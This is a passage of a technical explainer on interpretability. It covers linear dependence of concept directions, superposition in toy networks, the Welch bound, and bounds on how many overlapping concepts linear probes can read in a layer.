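Multiplying each direction by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and adding the results gives Σpᵢμᵢ − μ, which is zero. So the v directions have rank at most v − 1, even with perfect data. With three equally common languages whose means are equally far apart, the directions are 120 degrees apart, like the three arrows in the earlier example. Linear regression produces the same kind of dependence. The labels for the v languages add up to 1 on every text, so the fitted weights add up to zero. This dependence need not hold exactly for separately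 fitted logistic probes.

Subtracting the average over all concepts from each one also makes the directions linearly dependent, even if the concepts don't exclude each other. Hollowell's 171 emotion directions must add up to zero for this reason, so their rank is at most 170.

The direction for a composite concept can also depend linearly on the directions for its parts. If an overall score is the average of several other scores, linear regression gives it a probe that is exactly the average of their probes. But for two unrelated concepts that are each true half the time, the best weighted sum of their values explains only two thirds of the variation in whether both are true. If a linear probe can read this combination exactly, the activation must contain something beyond the write directions of the two parts.

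Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, looked for this kind of dependence among mathematical concepts, whose definitions state exactly what they are made of. For example, a monoid is a semigroup with an identity element. Across 14 such structures, the best weighted sum of the ingredients' directions explained only about 20 percent of a structure's direction, compared with 12 to 17 percent for randomly chosen concepts. When two pairs of structures differed by the same added requirement, the difference in direction within one pair was nearly unrelated to the difference within the other, with an average cosine of 0.03 to 0.06.

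So a concept can have a largely separate direction even if its definition is a simple combination of others. But the sample is small, and Gangloff computed the directions by averaging over texts about each concept. Directions built from questions about particular objects, such as whether a given group is abelian, were better at identifying which objects belong to which structure. Those directions might also combine more like the definitions do.

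### Concepts that occur together in the data

Fitted directions can overlap even if the model's write directions are orthogonal. Suppose "beard" and "necktie" have orthogonal write directions a₁ and a₂ of length one, and the two concepts are equally common in the probe's training images with a correlation of 0.5. The difference of means for "beard" is a₁ + 0.5a₂, because neckties are more common among images with beards. For "necktie", it is 0.5a₁ + a₂. The cosine between these two estimates is 0.8.

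*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari et al., 2025) studied this problem in two image classifiers using CelebA, a set of celebrity photos labeled with 40 attributes. Attributes that often occur together, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", had similar concept activation vectors, while attributes that rarely do, such as "mustache" and "makeup", had opposing ones. The researchers then trained the vectors with an added penalty on the cosines between them. After 300 rounds, the vectors were almost orthogonal and still separated images with and without each attribute nearly as well as before.

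This doesn't prove that the networks encode the attributes in orthogonal directions, because many different probes can detect each attribute. In a test with an image generator, adding the original "necktie" direction could also give the person a mustache, while the adjusted direction added only the necktie. This is better evidence that the original overlap was partly an artifact.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) calls a concept vector entangled if images containing some second concept consistently score higher along it than images without that concept. A researcher who uses such a vector to test whether a classifier relies on the first concept will partly measure its reliance on the second. In a skin cancer task, Nicolson and colleagues found that entanglement made the explanations impossible to interpret. The choice of negative examples, the images without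 the concept, could also change what a vector meant.

Balancing the probe's data removes only one source of correlation. A network trained on photos in which beards and neckties occur together might also represent them with overlapping directions. To separate the two effects, Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a set of artificial images that lets researchers control the network's training data and the probe's data separately. Researchers rarely have this control with language models. They can rewrite the stories used to find a direction, but they can't easily retrain the model on text where warmth and empathy are unrelated.

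Erogullari and colleagues' penalty also assumes a layer with many more dimensions than concepts. If there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions can't all be orthogonal, even with perfectly balanced data.

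## How can more than d concepts share one layer?

At most d directions can be orthogonal to each other, but a high-dimensional layer has room for far more than d that are nearly orthogonal. A network can tolerate the remaining overlap if few concepts are active at once. It can even benefit from overlap between concepts that tend to occur together.

### Nearly orthogonal directions

*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) calls two vectors ε-almost orthogonal if the cosine of the angle between them lies between −ε and ε. For ε = 0.1, the angle can be anywhere between about 84 and 96 degrees.

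Some extra directions are easy to find. In 4,096 dimensions, the coordinate axes give 4,096 orthogonal directions. A vector whose entries are all 1/64 or −1/64 has length one and a cosine of 1/64 or −1/64 with every axis. With the right signs, 4,096 such vectors are orthogonal to each other. Together with the axes, they make 8,192 directions, and the cosine between any two is at most 1/64 (about 0.016) in absolute value.

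Random signs show that far more directions fit. Let each of m vectors have d entries, and let a fair coin decide whether each entry is 1/√d or −1/√d. The cosine of two such vectors is the average of d independent random signs, so it is usually close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such averages stray, gives

probability that the cosine reaches ε or −ε ≤ 2e^(−dε²/2).

There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of vectors. By the union bound, the chance that at least one pair fails is at most the sum of the chances for each pair, which is less than m²e^(−dε²/2). If m is at most

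e^(dε²/4),

this is no more than 1, so a random draw has some chance of producing no bad pair at all. A set of m directions with every cosine smaller than ε must therefore exist.

Doubling d squares this number. For ε = 0.1, the argument guarantees 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million in 8,192. The guarantee can be useless in small layers. With 768 dimensions and the same ε, it is only six directions, although the axes alone provide 768. Luisto reports that the number of directions achievable in that case seems to lie between a thousand and a hundred thousand.

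Many papers cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for the same exponential growth. The lemma guarantees that a set of points can be mapped into a lower-dimensional space with little change in the distances between them. Luisto applies it to orthogonal vectors and finds that it guarantees only 13 directions in 768 dimensions when cosines can be as large as about a third. With the same limit, the random-sign argument guarantees about 1.8 billion. The lemma gives a weaker guarantee because it must hold for any set of points, and because converting distances to cosines roughly doubles the error.

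### The Welch bound

The previous section's formula for effective rank gives a lower limit on overlap. For m directions of length one, the effective rank is m/(1 + (m − 1)q), where q is the average squared cosine between two different directions. It can't exceed the number of modes, which is at most d. Rearranging gives

q ≥ (m − d)/(d(m − 1)).

The largest squared cosine is at least as big as the average, so some pair of directions must have a cosine of at least

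√((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

in absolute value. This is the Welch bound, published by L. R. Welch in 1974. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.016.

Random directions nearly match the minimum for q, since their root-mean-square cosine is 1/√4,096, also about 0.016. But a million directions form 500 billion pairs, and the largest cosine among them is typically about 0.11, seven times the bound. Careful placement can close this gap, as in constructions based on Kerdock codes, a family of error-correcting codes, which give more than 8 million directions in 4,096 dimensions with no cosine larger than 1/64.

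Interference from all the active concepts adds up, so a linear probe may fail to read the concepts even when the cosines are small. If fifty other concepts are active with value 1 and each overlaps a read direction by 1/64 with the same sign, they add 0.78 to that direction's score. Linear dependence also means that different value lists can produce the same activation, so the layer is useful only if most of those lists never occur.

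Trained networks also don't simply spread their vectors as far apart as possible. Luisto measured the cosines between GPT-2's input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and found an average of 0.27. For random vectors, the average would be close to zero. He notes that a token's embedding may combine several concept directions rather than being one itself.

### A small network that learns to overlap its concepts

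The modern account of superposition comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Researchers had already suspected that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues trained networks small enough for them to see it happen.

Each input is a list z of m concept values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into d numbers, h = Az, and then tries to rebuild it:

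ẑ = ReLU(AᵀAz + b).

(The original formula uses W for A and x for z.) ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b holds one constant, or bias, per concept. The network uses the same direction to write and read each concept. Training adjusts A and b to reduce the squared error, with errors on more important concepts weighted more heavily.

With five concepts of decreasing importance and d = 2, the result depends on how rare the concepts are:

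- When every concept is always active, the two most important get orthogonal directions, and the network ignores the other three.
- When each concept is absent 80 percent of the time, the network stores the four most important as two pairs. The directions in each pair are opposite, and the pairs are at right angles.
- When each is absent 90 percent of the time, all five directions appear, arranged as a pentagon.

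Without the ReLU, this change doesn't happen, however rare the concepts are, because the rebuilt list is a linear function of z whose matrix has rank at most d. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this to show that for uncorrelated concepts with equal variance, a linear decoder explains at most d/m of the variance on average. For a million such concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 0.4 percent. A network can reach the d/m limit by storing d concepts perfectly and ignoring the rest, so overlap has no advantage. If some concepts matter more, the best choice is to store the d most important ones.

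### What the ReLU does

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two concepts in one dimension. The write directions are 1 and −1, so h = z₁ − z₂, and the decoder returns ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first concept is active, with value 1, the scores before the ReLU are 1 and −1. The second score is pure interference, and the ReLU turns it into the correct answer, 0. The decoder is wrong only when both concepts are active. If both have value 1, they cancel out, and the decoder returns 0 for both.

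Suppose each concept is present independently with probability p and has value 1 when present. The decoder is wrong about both concepts when both are present, which happens with probability p², so the total expected squared error is 2p². Giving one concept the whole dimension and always guessing the average for the other has an error of p(1 − p). Sharing the dimension is therefore better when p is below one third. At p = 0.05, sharing has an error of 0.005, compared with 0.0475 for not sharing. The ReLU decoder then explains about 95 percent of each concept's variance, while the best linear decoder explains 50 percent for any p.

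The pentagon also needs the bias. Its neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.309, and all other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.809. If one concept is active with value 1 and the directions have length one, the five scores are

1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309.

The ReLU removes the two negative scores. A bias of −0.309 would remove the two small positive ones, but it would also lower the correct score to 0.691. Longer directions compensate for this, and with a length of 1.203 and a bias of −0.447, the output is exactly 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Elhage and colleagues saw a network learn the same pattern in training, with a negative bias and slightly longer directions. The correction is exact only when the concept has value 1, and a value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28.

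Two active concepts can cause much larger errors. If two neighbors are active with value 1, the decoder returns 1.447 for both and 0 for the rest, so it still identifies the right concepts. If concepts 1 and 3 are active, their sum points exactly along the direction of concept 2, which lies between them, so the decoder returns 0.447 for concept 2 and 0 for concepts 1 and 3. No other decoder could reliably do better, because concept 2 alone with value 0.618 gives the same activation. Linear dependence always creates this ambiguity, which does little harm here only because such pairs are rare.

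### Shapes in larger toy models

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important concepts in 30 dimensions. To measure how much of a dimension each concept gets, they divided the squared length of its direction by the sum of the squared projections of all the directions, including its own, onto that direction. The result is 1 for a concept orthogonal to all others, 1/2 for each concept in an opposite pair, and 2/5 for each concept in a regular pentagon.

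The shares can't add up to more than d. In the trained networks they clustered around a few fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles and 1/2 for opposite pairs. Opposite pairs were the usual arrangement over a wide range of concept rarity. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) later explained these shapes in *Spectral Superposition*. They prove that when the shares add up to d, the concepts form groups in mutually orthogonal subspaces. Within each group, the directions are spread evenly over the subspace, so the average squared cosine between them is as low as possible.

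Small changes in the data can switch the network from one shape to another. If five equally important concepts form a pentagon and one becomes slightly rarer, the other four directions can move toward its direction. Once that concept is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution drops it and arranges the remaining four as two opposite pairs.

Overlap also made the networks easier to attack. An attacker can make many small changes to other concepts, each of which slightly shifts the target concept's score. As superposition formed, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled, closely tracking the number of concepts per dimension.

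These experiments prove that training can produce superposition, but they are weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere. The networks only had to copy their inputs, the concepts were mostly independent, and the researchers chose how rare the concepts were. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, and they think the neat shapes may be partly a quirk of their model.

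### When overlap helps

Real concepts are often correlated. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always appear in the same texts, and let z₁ and z₂ be 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if not. One dimension is enough for both words if they share the write direction 1/√2. Reading either word back along the same direction gives (z₁ + z₂)/2, which is 1 when both words are present and 0 when neither is. The overlap helps here because each word contributes half of the other's correct reading, and the decoder needs no ReLU.

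*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a general condition, that the covariance matrix of the m concept values has rank r at most d. Every list of values that occurs then equals the average list plus a vector from one fixed r-dimensional subspace. Because r is at most d, we can choose A so that AᵀA is the projection onto this subspace. The projection leaves every vector in the subspace unchanged, so with suitable constants a linear decoder recovers all m values exactly, even if m is much larger than d.

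A two-dimensional layer can hold three concepts if, for example, every text is in exactly one of French, German and Japanese. Suppose the three write directions are 120 degrees apart, each with length √(2/3). The inner product of each direction with itself is 2/3, and with either of the others it is −1/3. A French text therefore scores 2/3 for French and −1/3 for both German and Japanese. Adding the constant 1/3 to each score gives exactly 1, 0 and 0.

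This is consistent with the limit of d linearly independent directions, which rules out exact linear reading of more than d concepts when their values can vary freely. Here they can't, because any two of the language values determine the third. In general, only r of the m values vary independently, and the others are fixed weighted sums of those r values plus constants. The write directions are still dependent, so some nonzero lists n still satisfy An = 0. But two lists of values that both occur never differ by such an n, so the ambiguous cases never arise.

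For exact linear decoding, it is also necessary that the covariance matrix of the concept values has rank at most d. A linear decoder's scores are weighted sums of the layer's d coordinates plus constants, so their covariance matrix has rank at most d. If the scores always equal the concept values, the two matrices are the same.

The decoder fails when a text breaks the usual pattern. If a text about Christmas never mentions December, the decoder outputs 0.5 for both words. If a text is in both French and German, it outputs 2/3 for each of those languages and −1/3 for the third. A text in all three languages has the same activation as a text in none, so no decoder can distinguish them. Tests on ordinary texts would not reveal any of these errors. Prieto and colleagues note that interference no longer matches the signal when the correlations in new data differ from those in the training data.

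### Autoencoders trained on word occurrences

To test this on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They treated the presence of each of the 10,000 most frequent words as a concept, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained the same kind of ReLU network that Elhage and colleagues used on 1.6 million such inputs.

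When the networks had few dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. With 200 dimensions, for instance, there were clear groups for sports, names and verbs. The clusters faded as the dimension grew to 800, but came back when training included weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Using a ReLU to remove interference requires directions with a length of about one, so their squared lengths add up to roughly the number of stored concepts. For the projection, the squared lengths need to add up to only d, so weight decay penalizes it less.

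In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighboring months often appear in the same passages. "Christmas" and "summer" were close to the months they occur with. No two months had orthogonal directions, yet a linear decoder explained 98 percent of their variance.

The ReLU and helpful interference often worked together. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely detected it. In real passages, other words, such as the band members' surnames, supplied much of the evidence, and the network explained over half of the word's variance. Context improved the reading in 81 percent of the passages that contained the word. When the same context appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU kept the output low. However, the bias makes readings too small in unusual contexts. For example, "Christmas" on its own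 produced a reading of 0.2 instead of 1.

Prieto and colleagues also counted how many words a network with 800 dimensions could recover. They counted a word as recovered if the decoder explained at least half of its variance. A linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 passed only with a nonlinear decoder. By this fairly lenient standard, the network stored several times more concepts than it had dimensions. Correlations made linear decoding easier in this experiment, but the number of words a linear decoder could recover was still below 800.

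The clusters are also weak evidence that a network stores each word well, because words for which the network explained less than 30 percent of the variance still clustered by meaning. A network can place a rare medical term among other medical terms because they appear in the same contexts, even if it can't detect whether that term was present.

These results seem to conflict with some of Elhage and colleagues' experiments, in which networks tended to give orthogonal directions to concepts that were active at the same times. But the values of those concepts, once active, were independent of each other, and a shared direction would have lost the difference between them. When there was too little room for orthogonal directions, the networks placed the concepts side by side or stored only their sum. The best arrangement depends on how much the values have in common.

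Such shapes can also arise without correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, using data in which no cities tended to occur together. Linear probes could still recover the cities' map coordinates from their vectors. Keeping only the part of each vector that held the coordinates reduced accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing that part reduced it to 22 percent. The network relied mostly on two numerical concepts, the coordinates, to locate a thousand cities, so counting a separate concept for each city would greatly overstate how much it had to store.

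### Neurons that respond to several concepts

A neuron here is a single coordinate of a layer. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Superposition can cause this, because if a layer of d neurons has more than d nonzero write directions, at least two of those directions must write to the same neuron. But polysemantic neurons also occur without superposition.

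Suppose a layer with two neurons stores two concepts along its axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one concept. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both concepts, but the directions are still orthogonal, and linear probes can read both values exactly. Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation changes what each neuron responds to but not the inner products between write directions. Those inner products determine whether the concepts overlap.

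A network may have reasons to use rotated directions even when it has plenty of room. To multiply two numbers x and y, it can use the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

Neurons that compute these squares respond to both x and y, although there are only two concepts to store. Chance can also make one neuron respond to several concepts. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues that had enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Random starting weights sometimes tied several concepts to the same neuron, and training that favored sparse activity kept them there.

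Concepts are more likely to line up with neurons when the layer's next operation treats each coordinate separately, as a ReLU does. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the compressed layer of their toy model and trained it with ten concepts and five neurons. Each neuron represented a single concept when the concepts were active at least half the time, but each concept used a pair of neurons when they were active at most 4 percent of the time. Five neurons form ten pairs, and each concept had its own pair, so every neuron was polysemantic.

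## How many overlapping concepts can linear probes still read?

Superposition works only if few concepts are active at once. The number of dimensions, d, has to grow roughly with the square of the number of active concepts, s, if probes must read every concept correctly on every possible input, but growth in proportion to s can be enough if they only have to work on typical inputs. The total number of concepts matters much less, because d only has to grow with its logarithm.

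### A guarantee for every input

Garg and colleagues ask how small d can be if linear probes must read all m concepts to within an error of ε on every input with at most s active concepts. The activation h = Az is a sum of write directions weighted by the concept values, which lie between −1 and 1. A designer may choose any read and write directions but must fix them before seeing the input. The design fails if any probe's error exceeds ε on even one allowed input.

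For a fixed ε, they prove two bounds:

- Order s² log m dimensions are enough.
- Order (s²/log s) log(m/s) dimensions are necessary.

"Order" means up to a constant factor that may depend on ε but not on m or s. The bounds differ by little more than a factor of log s. The number of dimensions needed roughly quadruples when the number of active concepts doubles, and it doubles when the total number of concepts is squared.

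To prove the first bound, we can give every write direction length one and use it as its own read direction. If every cosine between two directions is smaller than ε/s, then s active concepts with values of at most 1 produce interference below s × ε/s = ε. Random sign vectors can keep all cosines below a limit μ in a number of dimensions proportional to log m/μ², which becomes s² log m/ε² when μ = ε/s. The s is squared because each active concept can contribute only 1/s of the allowed error, and halving the allowed cosine requires four times as many dimensions.

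Suppose a layer stores m = 1,000,000 concepts, ten are active, and ε is 0.5. The cosines between concept directions must then stay below μ = 0.05. Randomly drawn directions meet this bound with probability at least one half if d is 2(2 ln m + ln 2)/μ², or about 22,700.

That result is for directions placed at random, and careful placement can do much better. In 4,096 dimensions, there are enough Kerdock directions for all one million concepts. The cosine between any two of them is at most 1/64, so ten active concepts interfere by at most 0.16, and 31 interfere by less than 0.5.

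### Why roughly s² dimensions are necessary

If each concept's read and write directions coincide, the Welch bound suggests that d must grow with the square of s. With many more concepts than dimensions, some pair of directions has a cosine of at least about 1/√d, so keeping every cosine below ε/s requires d to be at least about s²/ε². But Shi and colleagues point out that this limits only the proof method that bounds each cosine separately. A layer with separate read directions might need fewer dimensions, especially since write directions can nearly coincide without causing interference.

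Garg and colleagues therefore arrange the products bᵢ·aⱼ of read and write directions in an m × m matrix, C = BᵀA, whose row i lists how strongly probe i responds to each concept. C has rank at most d, and its diagonal entries lie within ε of 1. They show that if d is too small, some row i has s off-diagonal entries with the same sign that all exceed ε/s in absolute value. Activating only those s concepts moves probe i's score more than ε away from 0, the correct score when concept i is absent.

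The proof starts from a theorem by Noga Alon about matrices that are nearly the identity. An n × n identity matrix has rank n. If the off-diagonal entries may be nonzero but must stay below η in absolute value, the rank can fall, but only to order

log n/(η² log(1/η)).

The theorem holds for η between 1/√n and 1/2. Rescaling the rows of C makes its diagonal entries exactly 1, so the theorem applies with η close to ε/s. If d is below order (s²/log s) log m, at least one off-diagonal entry must exceed ε/s.

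One large entry is not enough to make a probe fail, so we next show that there are many. Keeping only some of the rows and the matching columns can't raise the matrix's rank, so the theorem also applies to every group of r = m/(4s + 1) concepts. With m = 1,000,000 concepts and s = 10, every group of about 24,400 concepts must contain an interfering pair.

The interfering pairs form a graph with one point per concept and one line per interfering pair. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of lines in a graph where every group of r points contains at least one line. Here the minimum is 2sm, or 20 million. Each line stands for at least one large entry in C, so at least one of C's million rows has 2s = 20 or more large entries. At least ten of these share a sign, and activating ten concepts whose entries share a sign breaks that row's probe.

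The lower bound requires ε to exceed √5 × s^(3/2)/√m. For a million concepts and ε = 0.5, this allows s up to 36. Shi and colleagues state the bound for ε below 0.5, s at most of order log m, and sufficiently large m. Garg and colleagues leave the constant in Alon's theorem unspecified, so their result describes how d must grow but doesn't give a minimum d for a particular layer.

### Thresholds, biases and activation functions

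Garg and colleagues prove that the same lower bound on the number of dimensions holds for concepts that are either present or absent if s is below √m, even though each probe only has to put its score on the correct side of a threshold.

We can see why by rescaling each probe so that its own concept contributes 1. The threshold must be at least 0, because an input with no active concepts scores 0, and below 1, because the concept alone scores 1. Suppose a probe responds to s other concepts, all with the same sign and each with a strength above 1/(s − 1). If the responses are positive, activating all s without the probe's own concept gives a score above 1, so the probe gives a false positive. If they are negative, activating s − 1 of them together with the probe's own concept gives a score below 0, so the probe misses its concept.

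Adding a bias only shifts the threshold, and an increasing activation function keeps the scores in the same order. So d must grow at the same rate for a neuron that takes a weighted sum, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. The bound does not apply to the polynomial construction, which needs only 2s + 1 dimensions, because its activations are not sums of write directions.

This is compatible with the toy networks, where a ReLU made a large difference, because those results are averages over inputs. When two concepts shared one dimension, the linear decoder explained half of each concept's variance however rare the concepts were, while the share explained by the ReLU decoder approaches 100 percent as the concepts become rarer. The ReLU decoder fails on inputs with both concepts present. These inputs hardly affect the average when the concepts are rare, but a guarantee for every input with s = 2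 must cover them.

For small layers, we can replace the unknown constants with exact numbers. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, compute the largest number of active concepts, s, at which some linear probe with a threshold still detects a given concept correctly on every input. This takes one linear program (an optimization with linear constraints) per concept. For 800 random directions in 400 dimensions, the hardest concept to read typically remained readable with up to eight concepts active. Across four widths from 50 to 400, with twice as many concepts as dimensions, the limit grew roughly as d^0.498. This is close to the square-root growth expected if d must grow as s².

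Training could raise or sharply lower this limit, depending on the loss function. Borobia and colleagues trained small networks on a toy task at the same four widths. Networks that minimized the fourth power of the error reached a limit of about ten active concepts at width 400. Those that minimized the squared error typically had at least one concept that no linear probe could read reliably once two were active. Some concept directions in these networks were so short that mixtures of the others could imitate them.

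### Nonlinear decoders need fewer dimensions

A decoder that considers all the concepts together can do better than separate probes. Compressed sensing studies how to reconstruct a long list of m numbers from a few weighted sums when most of the numbers are zero. Its classical result, as Garg and colleagues state it, is that on the order of s log(m/s) dimensions are enough to recover exactly every list with at most s nonzero values. The activation is still a linear sum of the write directions, but the decoder is nonlinear. The decoding method, called basis pursuit, picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activation.

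Suppose a layer has the earlier concept directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The activation (0.6, 0.8) could come from the second concept alone with value 1, or from the first and third with values 0.6 and 0.8. The absolute values sum to 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, and every other possible list has a sum above 1. Basis pursuit therefore returns the second concept alone. It can recover any single active concept in this layer, which separate linear probes can't do, but it would return the wrong list if the text contained the first and third concepts.

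Recovering a list of at most s active concepts is possible exactly when every set of 2s write directions is linearly independent, even though the full set of m directions is not. If two different lists gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2s write directions, with nonzero weights, that equals zero. Independence rules this out. Random directions almost surely meet this condition once d reaches 2s.

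Recovery can be possible in principle but still impractical, because the 2s directions may be nearly dependent and a decoder might have to search through every combination. Basis pursuit avoids the search but needs a stronger condition, such as restricted isometry, which requires A to roughly preserve the length of every vector with few nonzero entries. Random directions satisfy this condition with high probability when the number of dimensions is on the order of s log(m/s).

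In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) use this theory to argue that sparse coding can recover concepts from trained networks. The theory assumes that activations are sums of concept vectors, which they checked informally in an image model. The activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball added up to roughly the activation for a picture of both. Ten further examples also beat a baseline. This supports additivity for a few pairs of objects, but it is little evidence about the thousands of other properties an image has.

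The practical gain from nonlinear decoding is less clear. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) compared sparse autoencoders that choose 32 directions in a single step with ones that repeatedly find the best-matching direction and subtract its contribution. In a layer of the image model CLIP, the repeated method explained 76 percent of the variance and the single step 70 percent. In Qwen3-4B, both explained about 99.9 percent, but replacing the language model's activations with the reconstructions raised its prediction loss by 0.041 for the repeated method and 0.100 for the single step. Another iterative method, which adjusts all the values together, did no better than the single step in Qwen3-4B and got worse with more iterations, so the choice of algorithm mattered at least as much as nonlinearity.

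### Typical inputs

The s² in the guarantee comes from inputs whose active concepts all push one probe in the same direction. On a typical input, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. If the write directions are random, each overlap has a root-mean-square size of 1/√d and is equally likely to have either sign. The sum of s such overlaps behaves like a random walk with s steps, so the interference has a typical size, or spread, of

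√s × 1/√d = √(s/d).

Among m probes, the largest interference is about √(2 ln m) times the standard deviation, or 5.3 times for a million probes. Keeping it below ε takes about 2s ln m/ε² dimensions, which is proportional to s rather than s².

Vompa proves a bound of this form. It concerns one set of s active concepts, chosen without regard to the directions, while the guarantee of Garg and colleagues covers all sets at once. If the activation contains no noise and

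d ≥ (2s/ε²) ln(2m/δ),

then all m readings are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million concepts, ten active and ε = 0.5, this gives about 1,200 dimensions for an even chance of success and 1,500 for a 99 percent chance.

Treating the interference as normally distributed gives a slightly lower estimate of the dimensions needed. In 1,000 dimensions its standard deviation is 0.1, so an absent concept crosses a threshold of 0.5 only if its interference is at least five standard deviations. The chance of this is about 3 in 10 million, so a million probes produce about 0.3 false alarms per input. About 1,000 dimensions are therefore enough for most inputs, while a guarantee for every input requires 22,700 dimensions with random directions.

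Vompa checked the bell-curve estimate by simulating 40,000 inputs in each of many settings, with up to 4,096 concepts in up to 512 dimensions. The estimate closely matched the observed failure rate when failures were rare, which is the case that matters here. The simulated directions were random, so these results don't show whether the estimate also holds for trained networks.

### A million probes in 4,096 dimensions

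The table uses the same estimate to show how quickly probes become unreliable in a layer of realistic size. It assumes a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a value of 1 for every active concept, and a threshold of 0.5.

| Active concepts | Spread of interference | False alarms per input | Active concepts missed | Share of positive answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% |
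| 50 | 0.11 | 3 | almost 0 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 690 | 0.07 | 13% |
| 200 | 0.22 | 12,000 | 2.4 | 2% |

At 50 active concepts, the threshold is 4.5 times the spread, and an absent concept crosses it about three times in a million. At 200 active concepts, the threshold is only 2.3 times the spread, and the chance rises to 1.2 percent. That would be a respectable error rate for a single probe, but across nearly a million absent concepts it produces about 12,000 false alarms, compared with only about 198 correct detections.

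Raising the threshold to 0.7 would cut the false alarms to about 770, but the probes would miss about 17 of the 200 active concepts. Only about a fifth of the positive results would be correct. Reading a few chosen probes is much easier than searching all million for the active concepts.

These results are consistent with the earlier finding that a linear decoder can explain at most d/m of the variance for uncorrelated concepts, which is 0.4 percent here. That limit applies to estimating the concepts' values, which is a different task from detecting which concepts are active. With 50 active concepts, interference adds an average squared error of 50/4,096, or 0.012, to each reading. Over a million readings this adds up to about 12,200, while always answering 0 would give a total squared error of 50. The raw scores are therefore useless as estimates of all the values, but a threshold discards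 nearly all of the interference.

Borobia and colleagues also distinguish identifying which concepts are active from reading their values, in a theorem about d² random directions in d dimensions. When a random set of s concepts is active, thresholding the probe outputs recovers the set exactly, with high probability, for s up to order d/log d. But if each probe responds with exactly 1 to its own concept, the values that any linear decoder returns on those inputs have a typical error of at least order √(s/d).

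Probes can still do far worse on rare inputs than the table suggests. In this layer, the eight other concepts that overlap most positively with a given probe typically have cosines of about 0.07 with it. Activating only those eight pushes the probe's score past 0.5 even though its own concept is absent. A random input almost never contains such a set, but an attacker who knows the directions could look for one.

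### What the estimates assume

The table depends on concept directions being random and unrelated to which concepts occur together, which is not true of real concepts. The alignment concepts that Scherbakov and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B had a typical cosine of 0.31, compared with 0.016 for random directions. If those were write directions and each probe read along its own, 50 active concepts could produce interference with a spread of about 2.2 instead of 0.11. Other read directions might remove much of this interference, and overlap between concepts that occur together can help. The random estimate is therefore a baseline and may be too high or too low for a particular model.

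Borobia and colleagues compared trained directions with this baseline using 40 published matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from ordinary network layers. For each matrix, they calculated the smallest average interference that any linear readout could achieve. This was 0.6 to 20 percent above the theoretical minimum for the same number of directions and dimensions, while random directions came within 0.05 percent of that minimum.

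They also calculated a number of active concepts, s, at which there is certain to be at least one concept that linear probes cannot read on some input. The published matrices reached this threshold with 4 to 40 fewer active concepts than random directions did. The threshold describes only the worst concept on the worst input, so reaching it doesn't show that ordinary readings fail.

Fitting an autoencoder doesn't seem to cause the extra interference by itself. When the autoencoders were fitted to a randomly initialized copy of a model instead of the trained one, the average interference fell to within 0.7 percent of the minimum in all ten layers tested. That comparison covers one small language model. The measurements also count each learned direction as a concept, including directions that may never become active.

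The table gives every active concept a value of 1, but a concept with a value of 0.4 would usually fall below the threshold even without interference. Noise, or anything else the listed concepts don't cover, adds to the spread. The calculation also fixes the number of active concepts, and nobody knows that number for a typical token in a language model.

### Storing concepts is cheaper than computing with them

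A network must also compute new concepts from the ones it stores. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study tasks such as deciding, for many pairs of concepts, whether both members are present. Storing m′ yes-or-no answers can take as few as order log m′ neurons if few answers are "yes" at once, but computing them takes at least order √(m′ log m′) neurons for a broad class of tasks. They also construct networks that come within a logarithmic factor of this minimum.

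The lower bound comes from counting possible tasks. Suppose a single network design must be able to compute a given set of m′ pairs and output the answers in any order, with the weights setting the order. There are m′! orders, and specifying one takes about m′ log m′ bits. A network with a fixed number of d × d weight matrices and fixed precision has on the order of d² bits in its weights. So d² must be at least on the order of m′ log m′, however the network arranges its directions. As the number of answers grows, the network runs out of weights long before it runs out of space to store the answers.

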